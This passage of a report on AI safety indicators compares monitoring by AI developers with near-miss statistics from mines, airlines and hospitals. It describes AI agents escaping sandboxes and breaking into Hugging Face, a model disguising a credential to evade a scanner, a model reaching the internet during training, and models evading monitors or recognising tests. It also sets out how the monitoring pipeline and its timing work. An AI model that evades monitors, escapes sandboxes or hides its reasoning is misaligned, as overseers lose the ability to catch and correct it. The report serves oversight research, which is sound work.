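Both companies have since expanded their monitoring. In August OpenAI began to require it for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to all outside use of that model with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools and most other uses of the company's leading models. Anthropic built a classifier that checks high-risk evaluations in real time and can block actions,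 and it extended its after-the-fact reviews to most other internal use of agents.

Neither company's posts give a percentage for coverage, so "most" could mean 55% or 99%. Even an exact overall figure could mislead, because the risk may be concentrated in the activity that isn't monitored. Anthropic says its earlier monitoring work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the break-ins it disclosed in July took place. Developers should therefore report the monitored share of tool-using activity separately for training, evaluation, internal use and customers' use.

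The computing that monitoring requires is one reason for the gaps. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. To limit this, OpenAI runs a detector that needs little computing on everything and sends only suspicious activity to slower AI reviewers that need more.

### Whether the monitors catch anything, and how fast

A monitor that covers all activity is of little use if it misses most misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. The company then re-ran a small set of tasks on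 which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

The post gives no detection rate, and its severity judgements are debatable. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. An organisation that counts near misses properly would record this as harm avoided by luck, and would want to know what else was running on the machine.

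OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one incident, which the engineers knew all about when they built the system. A monitor should do well on the attack that prompted its design, yet Anthropic's new monitors failed a similar test on one of its own break-ins.

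OpenAI has a better way to find out what its first detector misses. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports, the company sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this detector for further review anyway. Suppose reviewers found 10 real problems in that 5%. The detector would have missed about 200 in total, and if it had correctly flagged another 800, its detection rate would be about 80%. This assumes that the reviewers themselves miss nothing, so the true rate would probably be lower. (The most advanced training runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, skip the first detector and go straight to review.)

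In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. If the alert has the highest priority, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour after detection, and detection itself may be slow. An hour is a long time, given that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions within hours.

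In practice the company has been faster at least once. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training got onto the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. One case doesn't show how long reviews usually take to begin, so a developer could publish the median time from action to human review, along with the times for the slowest 5% of cases, which probably include those on nights and weekends.

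False alarms also affect speed, because they lead to alert fatigue. OpenAI warned users in September that its monitoring might pause or stop legitimate work, but did not say how often. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines call for live monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches nearly all real problems. As with Claude Code's classifier, a recall figure is of little use without the number of false alarms.

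### When a system can evade its monitor

An AI model may be able to behave differently when it recognises a test, or leave incriminating plans out of the reasoning that a monitor reads. Its results on these checks would then improve without its behaviour getting any safer. A refinery's pressure gauge does not have this problem, because a pipe cannot learn how the gauge works.

If a developer penalises a model every time the monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without stopping the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid giving the model this incentive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, in its guidelines, advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's reasoning. In the same guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits above which work stops.

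OpenAI defines "monitorability" as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In September, it reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. These tests were deliberately hostile, and OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in its reasoning.

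The result still affects how to interpret another of the company's figures. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, for example, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. A fall in the number of near-miss reports is ambiguous in the same way.

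Checks that don't rely on the model's reasoning can help settle the question. In one, OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking exercises and left decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the exercise. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This supports the view that Astra really behaves better, unless it recognised the decoys. Network logs are harder to evade, because they record connections to the outside whatever the model wrote about them, provided that the model can't alter the logs.

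## Whether the indicators predict harm

Every leading indicator depends on the assumption that the events it counts share causes with the harm people fear. If that is true, a rise in these common events should come before a rise in the rarer harm, and fixing their causes should prevent some of that harm. Otherwise, an organisation can improve the figure for years without making anyone safer, as BP did with its injury rate at Texas City. Researchers have tested the assumption in mines, on construction sites, at airlines and in hospitals, with mixed results. For AI, the most specific figures come from a simulation.

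### The accident triangle

In 1929 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. For every accident that caused a major injury, he wrote, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. A later version, based on 1,753,498 reported accidents in 21 industrial groups, had 1 serious injury at the top, then 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no loss. Its originators, quoted in Hollnagel's (2015) slides on safety myths, called it foolish to direct all effort at the few serious events when the 630 events with only property damage or no loss offered more to work with.

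The ratios may well describe the accidents in those files, but people often misread them as a law, under which removing accidents from the bottom of the triangle must shrink the top in proportion. Hollnagel lists fixed ratios as a myth. Manuele (2011) wants safety professionals to abandon the belief, which he traces to Heinrich's books, that reducing accident frequency will equally reduce severe injuries.

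The safety researcher Andrew Hale proposed a narrower version of the idea, in which minor and major accidents can share causes when they belong to the same scenario, such as falls from ladders or leaks from a pipe. A triangle that mixes scenarios is not very informative. Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious reportable incidents, cited in *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), supports this. It found that frequent, less severe incidents provided information about the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard.

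In the invented hospital, nurses stop 10 wrong doses a month at the bedside, and the tool causes 0.1 serious harms a month, a ratio of 100 to 1. This ratio could mislead by mixing scenarios if nurses mostly notice doses that are too high, while most serious harm comes from doses that are too low.

| Type of error | Doses nurses stop per month | Serious harms per month | Near misses per serious harm |
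|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 9 | 0.02 | 450 |
| Too low | 1 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| All | 10 | 0.10 | 100 |

If an update halved the number of doses that were too high, near misses would fall by 45% and serious harm by only 10%. If another update doubled the number of doses that were too low, serious harm would rise by 80%, but near misses would rise only from 10 to 11 a month, which would be easy to miss. The hospital would do better to track the two types of error separately, even though the count of low doses would be small.

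### Mines

Yorio and colleagues also ran one of the largest tests of whether minor events predict deaths. Using official records of 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017, they checked whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a fatal event in the next, after adjusting for hours worked. The odds of a fatal event were 3% higher for each extra near miss, 2% higher for each injury that caused lost working days or restricted duties, and 4% higher for each less serious reportable injury. Permanently disabling injuries, the closest to death in severity, had no significant link with later deaths.

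An earlier study of an overlapping set of mines found the reverse for injuries. Of the three kinds, only disabling injuries predicted deaths. Near misses were the only category that predicted deaths in both studies. That fits Hale's correction, because American mines must report certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt, including roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment, and events like these also kill miners. Hospital staff can report far more varied events as near misses, so a hospital's total might predict deaths less well.

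The effect in mines is small, though. There were 413 fatal events, so at most one mine in 60 had a fatal event in the 12 years. Ten extra near misses would raise the odds of a death the following year by about a third, but a typical mine would still be very unlikely to have one.

The correlation may also reflect differences between types of mine, because the statistical models adjusted for hours worked but not for mine type. An underground coal mine probably has more roof falls and more deaths than a gravel pit. That alone could produce the correlation, even if a rise in near misses at any one mine did not predict more deaths there. A regulator could still use the result to decide which mines to inspect. But a mine manager who wants to know whether this year is more dangerous than last year needs a test that compares each mine with itself over time.

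The researchers also found that in the year after a fatal event, mines reported 67% more near misses, while their injury counts did not change significantly. The most likely explanation is that a death makes people more willing to report near misses.

### Construction and oil

Salas and Hallowell (2016), in *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators*, analysed more than 60,000 data points from 261 contractors in oil and gas construction. They combined measures of safety activity into a few factors and used these to predict each contractor's injury figures. Salas's dissertation, *Leading Indicators of Oil and Gas Construction Safety* (2015), lists the factors as risk management during the work, workforce engagement and monitoring, and non-routine safety actions. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.73 for recordable injuries and 0.53 for a measure of severity. The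 predictions therefore account for about 53% and 28% of the variation in these rates, the squares of the correlations.

These are strong results by the standards of the field, and the models also fitted data from new contractors. A larger study, *Testing the associations between leading and lagging indicators* (2019), compared safety assessments of 2,198 construction contractors with their recorded injuries and also found that contractors with better safety management scores had different injury rates. But a score that helps a client choose a safe contractor may not show when that contractor is becoming less safe. Recordable injuries are also mostly minor, so a model that predicts them well might still fail to predict an explosion.

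*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) focuses on hazards that can kill. Trained assessors at 31 utility and construction firms counted hazards with more than 1,500 joules of energy, such as a suspended load or a fall from over four feet. They recorded the share that had a direct control, meaning a safeguard that still works if somebody makes a mistake. This share measures safeguard coverage, much like the share of excessive test doses that the hospital's dose ceiling blocks. Over the next four months, each extra percentage point of coverage was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths.

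This result is encouraging for anyone who checks safeguards directly, but the evidence is limited. The firms volunteered, and only 23 produced usable coverage scores. They had 106 serious injuries and deaths in the full 22 months of records, so the four-month follow-up probably included only about 20. Coverage was not significantly linked to the overall injury rate, and firms with more coverage had more injuries that led to restricted work or a job transfer.

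In the same study, firms with better safety briefings before each job went on to record more serious injuries, not fewer. Bayona and colleagues suggest that these firms may report injuries more openly. If so, differences in openness could also have strengthened or weakened the study's other results.

Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* and found little published empirical research on indicators for major accidents. They write that one would expect a logical connection between leading and lagging indicators, but that nobody had demonstrated it. In *Predicting Construction Safety Performance*, Alruqi describes the links between leading and lagging indicators in construction as inconsistent from study to study.

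Some of that inconsistency may come from timing. Yorio and colleagues describe a five-year study of one infrastructure project in which the number of safety talks and audits predicted later injury rates, and injury rates predicted later talks and audits. If managers hold more talks after a bad month and injuries then fall, talks can be associated with more injuries or fewer, depending on the time between the two measurements. The same could happen with AI. If a hospital checks the dosing tool more often after a patient is hurt, the months with the most checks will follow the months with the most harm.

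### Airlines and hospitals

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found no sign that major American airlines with higher rates of non-fatal events had a higher risk of passenger deaths. Their article, *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), covers January 1990 to March 1996 and compares each airline's rate of non-fatal events with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed.

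| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Every correlation is negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death rates. If the accident triangle held, the correlations would be positive and serious accidents would be the best predictor. Trends in non-fatal events did not predict trends in deaths either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at the major domestic airlines doubled while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

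Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, though they think safety staff should still learn from each one. The first claim goes a little too far, because their own article shows how poorly deaths measure an airline's safety. The long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents from 1987 to 1996. USAir accounted for over half of the losses (after weighting each accident by the share of passengers killed), but even if all the airlines were equally safe, one of them would have a share that large by chance about 11% of the time. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'.

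If luck largely determines which airlines have deaths, no indicator can correlate strongly with those deaths. A correlation across only a few airlines is also imprecise. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation of −0.34 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.80 to 0.37, which includes positive correlations large enough to be useful. These data are good evidence against ranking airlines by incident counts, but weak evidence that incidents and deaths are unrelated.

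Regulators in England have used the national database of patient safety incidents to assess hospitals. So Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether a hospital's reporting rate indicated how safe it was. They found no significant link between reporting rates and mortality, but hospitals whose staff reported more incidents faced fewer legal claims, the opposite of what one would expect if more reports meant more harm.

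Yorio and colleagues mention similar reversals elsewhere. In some construction studies, deaths became more likely as companies pushed already low injury counts towards zero. In a comparison of American states, those with high death rates at work tended to have low rates of non-fatal injury. One explanation is that people under pressure for good figures hide injuries, which are much easier to hide than deaths, and so also hide the dangers that caused them.

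These studies suggest that specific indicators predict harm better than general ones. The more encouraging results come from dangerous events that mines must report by law and from direct checks on safeguards against lethal hazards. Totals that mix many kinds of event and depend on people's willingness to report them have predicted harm poorly.

### The evidence for AI

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, tested two leading indicators for hospitals that run many AI agents. One was the share of agents with no active owner, perhaps because the person responsible had left. The other was the share operating outside their approved settings. They correlated each indicator's value in one month with the rate of agent-related incidents in the next.

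| Hospital | Beds | Agents at the start | Correlation with next month's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 | 4 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Medium | 400 | 10 | 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Large | 800 | 22 | −0.47 to −0.48 |

These correlations come from simulations of three invented hospitals, using only the runs in which nobody governed the agents. The researchers assumed, for example, that each agent had a basic 8% chance per month of straying from its approved role and a 5% chance of losing its owner. They then simulated six months at each hospital 1,000 times. In these runs, the indicators seem to give a moderate warning at the small and medium hospitals and point the wrong way at the large one.

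Prakash and colleagues say that they used a simulation because no real data existed from hospitals using their framework, and that they did not calibrate the probabilities against real agents. The correlations therefore follow from the assumptions. If the simulated agents had strayed half as often, or if straying had led to incidents only after three months, the figures could have been quite different.

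The negative correlations probably reflect trends in the simulation. The researchers suspect that incident rates at the large hospital levelled off while the two indicators kept rising. Six months of data provide only five pairs of consecutive months. Any two figures that both rise over that period will correlate, whether or not one is an early sign of the other. Events such as misused tools and exposed patient data counted as incidents in the simulation even if they injured no one.

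None of the studies described in earlier sections tested whether override rates, workaround rates or counts of near-miss reports predicted later harm from AI. The nearest evidence concerns individual events with older technology. Drug errors were more common when the Dutch nurses used workarounds, and harmful drug events were more common after inappropriate alert overrides than after appropriate ones. These results make it plausible that a ward with more workarounds or more inappropriate overrides will have more harm, but they do not show that a rise in either rate gives advance warning.

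Individual AI incidents can't show whether an indicator predicts harm. OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May 2026, two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. To know whether such activity is a good predictor, one would also need to know how often it occurs when no break-in follows, and how often break-ins happen without it.

### Why a real link is hard to find

A good indicator could fail a test like these simply because serious harm is so rare. Suppose 100 hospitals use the dosing tool and average 1.2 serious harms a year each. Some are more dangerous than others, so their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 around that average. For rare, independent events, chance adds a variance equal to the average. Even an indicator that measured each hospital's true risk perfectly would therefore have an expected correlation with one year's harm count of only

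$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 1.2}} \approx 0.48$$

If the hospitals counted only one harm in eight, the best possible correlation would drop to about 0.19. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.19 would probably call the indicator weak, even though it was perfect. Ten years of complete counts would raise the best possible correlation to 0.87, but by then the supplier would have replaced the tool many times.

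Reporting habits can also create a false link between near misses and harm. Suppose the tool is equally dangerous at two hospitals. At the first, nurses report 6 near misses a year and staff recognise one serious harm in eight. The second has trained its staff well, so they report 18 near misses and recognise three harms in eight. Both figures are three times as high at the second hospital, and researchers who studied many such pairs would wrongly conclude that near misses predict harm. The bias can run in the opposite direction if researchers count harm from an independent source, such as death records, because hospitals that encourage reporting may also be better at fixing problems. More reports would then go with fewer deaths.

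Acting on a warning can also make an indicator look less predictive than it is. Suppose an update triples the tool's risk at ten hospitals, near misses triple too, and all ten go back to the old version within nine days. By the end of the year they will have had about as many serious harms as other hospitals. A researcher who compared the spike in near misses with the year's harm would see no connection and might call it a false alarm. The indicator would look most accurate at hospitals that ignored it. The same distortion makes a sepsis model seem less accurate when doctors respond to it, and it affects any indicator that an organisation acts on.

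### A study that could settle the matter

A convincing test would need many sites. Together, 200 hospitals of the invented hospital's size would produce 400,000 dosing recommendations and 20 serious harms a month, or 240 harms a year. The researchers could pick out the highest fifth of the year's 2,400 monthly readings of an indicator. If the indicator were useless, about 48 of the 240 harms would follow those readings. If the risk after a high reading were twice the risk after the others, about 80 would. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance if the harms were independent.

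The hospitals would have to use the same definitions, fixed before the study began. An override might be any signed dose that differs from the recommended one by more than 10%, and a near miss might be a wrong dose that a nurse stops at the bedside. Bayona and colleagues used a method that would be useful for checking that people apply such definitions consistently. Their assessors had to pass a test marked against an answer key, and researchers then independently rated some of the same jobs. The team dropped firms whose assessors agreed too little with other raters.

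Auditors would need to check the reporting of both near misses and harm. They could use the audit methods described earlier to estimate each hospital's reporting fraction every few months and correct its near-miss count. For harm, reviewers who did not know the indicator readings would search patients' records, including admissions to other hospitals. This search would be the most expensive part of the study, but the study could not succeed without it. If the hospitals counted only one harm in eight, the comparison would be between about 6 and 10 harms out of 30, and the study would detect the difference only about 40% of the time.

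The researchers should also choose the time lags in advance. An overdose may cause a bleed within days and an underdose a stroke after three months, so a single lag would miss one of them. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) similarly examined a series of incident rates at a chemical manufacturer to find out when a staff safety survey stopped predicting them. But each extra lag or indicator adds another chance of finding a link by luck, so the researchers should name one main comparison before they see any data. They should also compare each hospital with itself over time, which would avoid the problem with the mining study. Finally, they should check that the indicator predicts harm better than the hospital's past record of harm does.

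Staggered updates would help to separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. The supplier could randomly divide the 200 hospitals into four groups of 50 and update one group a month. A new training course or a busy winter would affect all four groups, but only the updated hospitals would have the new version. If that version tripled the risk, near misses at the first 50 hospitals would rise from 500 a month to 1,500, while near misses at the other 150 would stay the same. The update would also cause about 10 extra serious harms at the first 50 for each month it stayed in use, though some would take months to appear. The researchers could then see whether near misses rose before serious harms did. Staggering is also safer than updating every hospital at once, because the supplier could withdraw a bad version before most patients were exposed to it.

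If a hospital withdraws a dangerous version after a warning, the harm may never happen, and the warning can look like a false alarm. Leaving the version running to test the warning would be unethical, so hospitals should record what they did about each warning and when. Researchers could also test whether having the indicators reduces harm. They would randomly choose 100 of 200 hospitals to receive monthly reports on the indicators and act on them, while the other 100 carried on as usual. Successful prevention would then count in the indicators' favour. An independent committee would see the data from both groups and step in if any hospital looked dangerous. If the reports prevented 30% of serious harm, the first group would have about 84 serious harms in a year and the second about 120, and the study would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more hospitals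 or more time if harms clustered at a few sites.

The study would have to include several tools from different suppliers, because most updates are probably harmless and a single tool might go a year without a dangerous one. AI developers would find it even harder to run such a test on break-ins by their agents, since the whole industry has disclosed too few for a statistical analysis. They could instead test whether their routine checks predict a more common outcome, such as an agent getting out of its sandbox.

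Hospitals that can't wait for a large trial could similarly examine each step from accepted errors to patient harm separately. An audit of a few thousand doses would show whether wards with more accepted errors also give patients more wrong doses. An audit of that size would be enough because wrong doses are far more common than serious injuries. Existing medical research could then help estimate how often a wrong dose of a particular drug causes a bleed or a stroke.

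## Setting thresholds and acting on them

A hospital that already uses an AI tool has to choose a few indicators now, because a study showing which ones predict harm would take years. It also has to decide which readings require action, and agree on that action before anyone is under pressure to keep the tool running. Safety engineers have a routine for this, but it needs some changes for software that a supplier updates every few months.

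### Six steps for the dosing tool

The invented hospital can follow HSE's six steps for its dosing tool. The first is to put somebody in charge and involve senior managers, who are the main users of the results. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that share responsibility for each AI model among three people, including a clinical lead. This brings in more expertise, but each person may assume that another is dealing with an alarm, so every indicator should have a single owner.

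Step two is to decide what could go wrong. The dosing tool could give a patient too much or too little of a drug. HSE advises measuring only a few critical safeguards, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list.

In step three, the hospital lists its safeguards, states what each should achieve and sets a lagging indicator to show whether it did. Testing should keep a worse version of the tool from reaching doctors. Doctors should reject wrong recommendations, the dose ceiling should block every excessive dose, and pharmacists should stop any wrong doses that remain. The ceiling doesn't block doses that are too low, so the tests of doctors and pharmacists need to include many low doses.

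Step four adds leading indicators and alarm levels, which HSE calls tolerances. The management team should set these levels, not the person who does the work. If a head of pharmacy chose the alarm level for pharmacists' mistakes, they would be deciding when to involve their own boss.

| Safeguard | Indicator | Denominator | Data source | Owner | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update testing | Leading: past cases that a new version gets wrong | 1,000 past cases | Test before each release | Software manager | 129 or more |
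| Update testing | Lagging: wrong recommendations in live use | 2,000 recommendations | Estimate from monthly review of 150 | Software manager | Over 290 |
| Doctors | Leading: seeded errors rejected | 50 seeded errors | Monthly test | Medical director | 31 or fewer |
| Doctors | Leading: override rate | 2,000 recommendations opened | Prescribing log | Medical director | Below 8% or above 12% |
| Doctors | Lagging: wrong recommendations accepted | 100 accepted recommendations | Same monthly review | Medical director | 6 or more |
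| Dose ceiling | Leading: excessive test doses that get through | 60 test doses | Weekly test | Software manager | 1 |
| Dose ceiling | Lagging: unauthorised excessive doses in live use | All signed orders | Nightly search that adds split orders together | Software manager | 1 |
| Pharmacists | Leading: seeded errors caught | 30 seeded errors | Monthly test | Head of pharmacy | 13 or fewer |
| Pharmacists | Lagging: wrong doses stopped at the bedside | 6,000 recommendations a quarter | Quarterly chart audit | Head of pharmacy | 20 or more |

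The table uses "lagging" as HSE does, for measures that change after a safeguard has failed. Most of these measures would still change before a patient came to serious harm. The alarm levels assume that doctors normally reject 80% of wrong recommendations, pharmacists catch 70% of seeded errors and the audit finds about 10 stopped doses a quarter.

For step five, data collection, HSE wants one person to gather the figures and present them on a single sheet, with each lagging indicator beside the leading indicators for the same safeguard. In step six, managers review the indicators and alarm levels. HSE suggests doing this every few years, which is too slow for this tool because a new version comes out every three months. A three-year gap would span a dozen versions, so the hospital should at least check after each update that the indicators still fit.

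### Control charts

A control chart plots an indicator over time, with limits that show how far it would normally move by chance. The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the average. For an override rate of 10% on 2,000 recommendations, they are:

$$0.10 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{2000}} = 0.10 \pm 0.02$$

The hospital would therefore investigate a rate below about 8% or above about 12% (fewer than 160 overrides in a month or more than 240). If nothing has changed, chance alone should trigger an investigation about once in 30 years. Limits of two standard errors would detect changes sooner but produce a false alarm about every two years, which is tolerable for one indicator but not for fifty.

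Managers have reason to investigate when the override rate falls below the lower limit, even if it looks as though doctors are coming to trust a good tool. Suppose that, out of 2,000 recommendations, doctors normally reject 160 wrong ones and 40 correct ones, a rate of 10%. If they accepted all the correct ones, the rate would fall only to 8%. A rate well below that must have another cause. Either the tool is making fewer errors, the doctors are missing more of them, or the software has stopped recording some overrides.

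The chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the true rate dropped from 10% to 9%, the monthly figure would have only about a 5% chance of falling below the lower limit, and the hospital would wait 18 months on average for an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small differences. Each month, the hospital subtracts the number of overrides from 190, which is halfway between the usual 200 and the 180 it wants to detect, and adds the result to a running total that it never lets fall below zero. If the true rate is 9%, the total grows by about 10 a month. If it set the alarm at 40, the hospital would detect the change in about five months on average and have a false alarm only once every few decades.

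If doctors had been accepting most of the tool's errors from the start, neither chart would show it, so the hospital should audit the starting period before using it to set the limits.

### Charting the time between rare events

Monthly counts don't work well for serious harm. At an average of 0.1 incidents a month, the count would be zero in about nine months out of ten. The lower limit would also be below zero, so even a long run of months without an incident could never signal an improvement.

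The alternative is to chart the gap between one event and the next. The dosing tool causes one serious harm per 20,000 recommendations on average. If harms occur independently, the chance that a gap lasts longer than $n$ recommendations is:

$$P(\text{gap} > n) = e^{-n/20{,}000}$$

If the harm rate had not changed, a second harm within 1,000 recommendations (about two weeks) would occur only 5% of the time, and a gap of more than 60,000 recommendations (30 months) would be equally rare. A short gap is therefore a reason to investigate at once instead of waiting for the month's total, and a very long one is some evidence that the tool has become safer. Measuring the gap in recommendations instead of days avoids mistaking low use for improved safety.

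The same method can flag an unusually long gap between reports. Nurses send the hospital about six near-miss reports a year. At that rate, only about 5% of gaps would last more than six months, so after a gap that long somebody should ask the nurses whether they have stopped seeing wrong doses or stopped reporting them.

### Overdispersion

The limits of 8% and 12% are valid only if every recommendation has the same independent chance of being overridden. Real hospitals don't meet this condition, because new doctors arrive together, patients are sicker in winter, and one sceptical consultant may reject a hundred recommendations in a busy month. Override rates therefore vary more than chance alone predicts, which is called overdispersion.

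Suppose these ordinary changes make the true override rate vary from month to month with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Chance alone has a standard deviation of 0.67 points, so the combined standard deviation is 1.2 points (the square root of the sum of the squares). The rate would then fall outside the 8% and 12% limits in nearly 10% of months, or about once a year instead of once in 30 years.

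More data can make this problem worse. A supplier that pooled data from 100 such hospitals would have 200,000 recommendations a month, and its limits would narrow to 9.8% and 10.2%. If a busy winter shifted every hospital's rate by a percentage point, the supplier would get an alarm even though the tool was working as usual.

As'ad recommends the Laney adjustment when near-miss rates are overdispersed. For each month, an analyst calculates how many standard errors the rate is from the average, then uses the typical change between consecutive months to estimate how much these values vary. If they vary 1.8 times as much as expected by chance, the analyst sets the limits 1.8 times as far from the average. The limits for the override rate would then be about 6.4% and 13.6%.

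Wider limits reduce false alarms but also hide real problems. The hospital should first look for causes it can fix, or chart different groups separately, and widen the limits only for the variation that remains. For example, if the extra variation comes from new doctors who accept almost everything in their first month, the hospital should train them better. As'ad also suggests combining months into quarters for services that handle few cases, which steadies the rate but delays a warning by up to two months.

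False alarms also add up across indicators, as they do in drift checks. Even without overdispersion, the nine indicators in the table would produce at least one false alarm in about 4% of months. HSE suggests a traffic-light summary in which a company's overall light can turn red if any site is red. With 100 hospitals, that light would be red by chance in about 98% of months. Showing how many hospitals had alarms would be much more informative.

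### Reading several indicators together

HSE gives managers two rules for interpreting conflicting results from leading and lagging indicators. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging indicator is satisfactory, the leading indicators probably measure something too far from the safeguard, such as general induction training instead of competence at a particular task. If the leading indicators are on target but the lagging indicator is poor, the safeguard probably doesn't work.

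The first rule is risky when the lagging indicator depends on reports. A satisfactory count of six near-miss reports a year might mean that pharmacists are catching most wrong doses, or that nurses report only 5% of the wrong doses they stop. The hospital should check what fraction of near misses nurses report before it discards a worrying leading indicator.

Override rates need this kind of comparison more than most measures. The table shows three ways in which the rate could fall.

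| Situation | Tool's errors | Errors rejected | Correct advice rejected | Override rate | Seeded errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual month | 200 | 160 | 40 | 10% | 40 of 50 | 40 |
| Doctors accept more good advice | 200 | 160 | 5 | 8.25% | 40 of 50 | 40 |
| Tool has improved | 140 | 112 | 38 | 7.5% | 40 of 50 | 28 |
| Doctors check less carefully | 200 | 120 | 30 | 7.5% | 30 of 50 | 80 |

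In the second row, overrides fall but doctors catch as many errors as before, so the hospital doesn't need to intervene. The last two rows have the same override rate but call for opposite responses. When the tool has improved, doctors still catch 80% of the seeded errors. When they check less carefully, they catch only 60%, and twice as many wrong doses go on to the pharmacist.

One month's results may not be conclusive. If doctors were catching 60% of errors, the seeded test would reach its alarm level of 31 or fewer about 66% of the time, and the review of 100 accepted recommendations would reach its alarm level only about 27% of the time. If the override rate is low and doctors catch, for example, 33 seeded errors, it is sensible to run another test straight away, even though the seeded result alone is within its limits.

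### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Indicators are of little use if staff have to debate what to do after every alarm. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for examining tissue samples, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds and links them to investigation, escalation, a supervised update or temporary suspension. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* describes a similar range of responses, from reviewing a tool to withdrawing it, depending on the risk. The invented hospital could adopt four responses.

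| Response | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any indicator reaches its alarm level | The owner checks the data and individual cases within one working day |
| Restrict | The problem affects one drug or group of patients | Doctors stop using the tool for those patients |
| Roll back | A problem appears after an update | The software manager restores the previous version |
| Stop | Two safeguards fail together, or the tool makes care more dangerous than working without it | Doctors calculate doses themselves |

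The stopping point should depend on what would replace the tool. Suppose doctors working without it would prescribe 60 wrong doses a month. With the tool, they normally accept 40 wrong recommendations, so stopping it over a minor problem could harm patients. If they started accepting 80, stopping would be safer. The hospital can estimate how many wrong doses doctors would prescribe without the tool from cases in which they record their own answer before seeing its recommendation. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises that thresholds should be clinically relevant as well as set in advance. Clinical relevance is important because, with enough data, a chart can detect changes too small to affect any patient. Comparing the tool with its replacement is one way to choose a clinically relevant threshold.

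Rolling back also takes preparation. The supplier has to keep the old version available, and somebody has to check that it still works with the hospital's other software. Neither rolling back nor automatic retraining will help if the cause is a change in the patients or in how carefully doctors check the model's output. Both papers on medical imaging recommend finding the cause before changing the model, and *PRIME 2.0* adds that developers should repeat all the original tests afterwards.

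Someone on duty must have the authority to act, including at night. When OpenAI's monitoring flagged a training run in September 2026, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (Mediafax). OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening.

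These schemes are mostly recommendations. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found limited mature evidence from AI systems in routine care and little detail about how hospitals should correct problems. Nobody has shown that these four responses work better than three or five, or that a one-day deadline works better than a two-day one.

### Pauses and restrictions in practice

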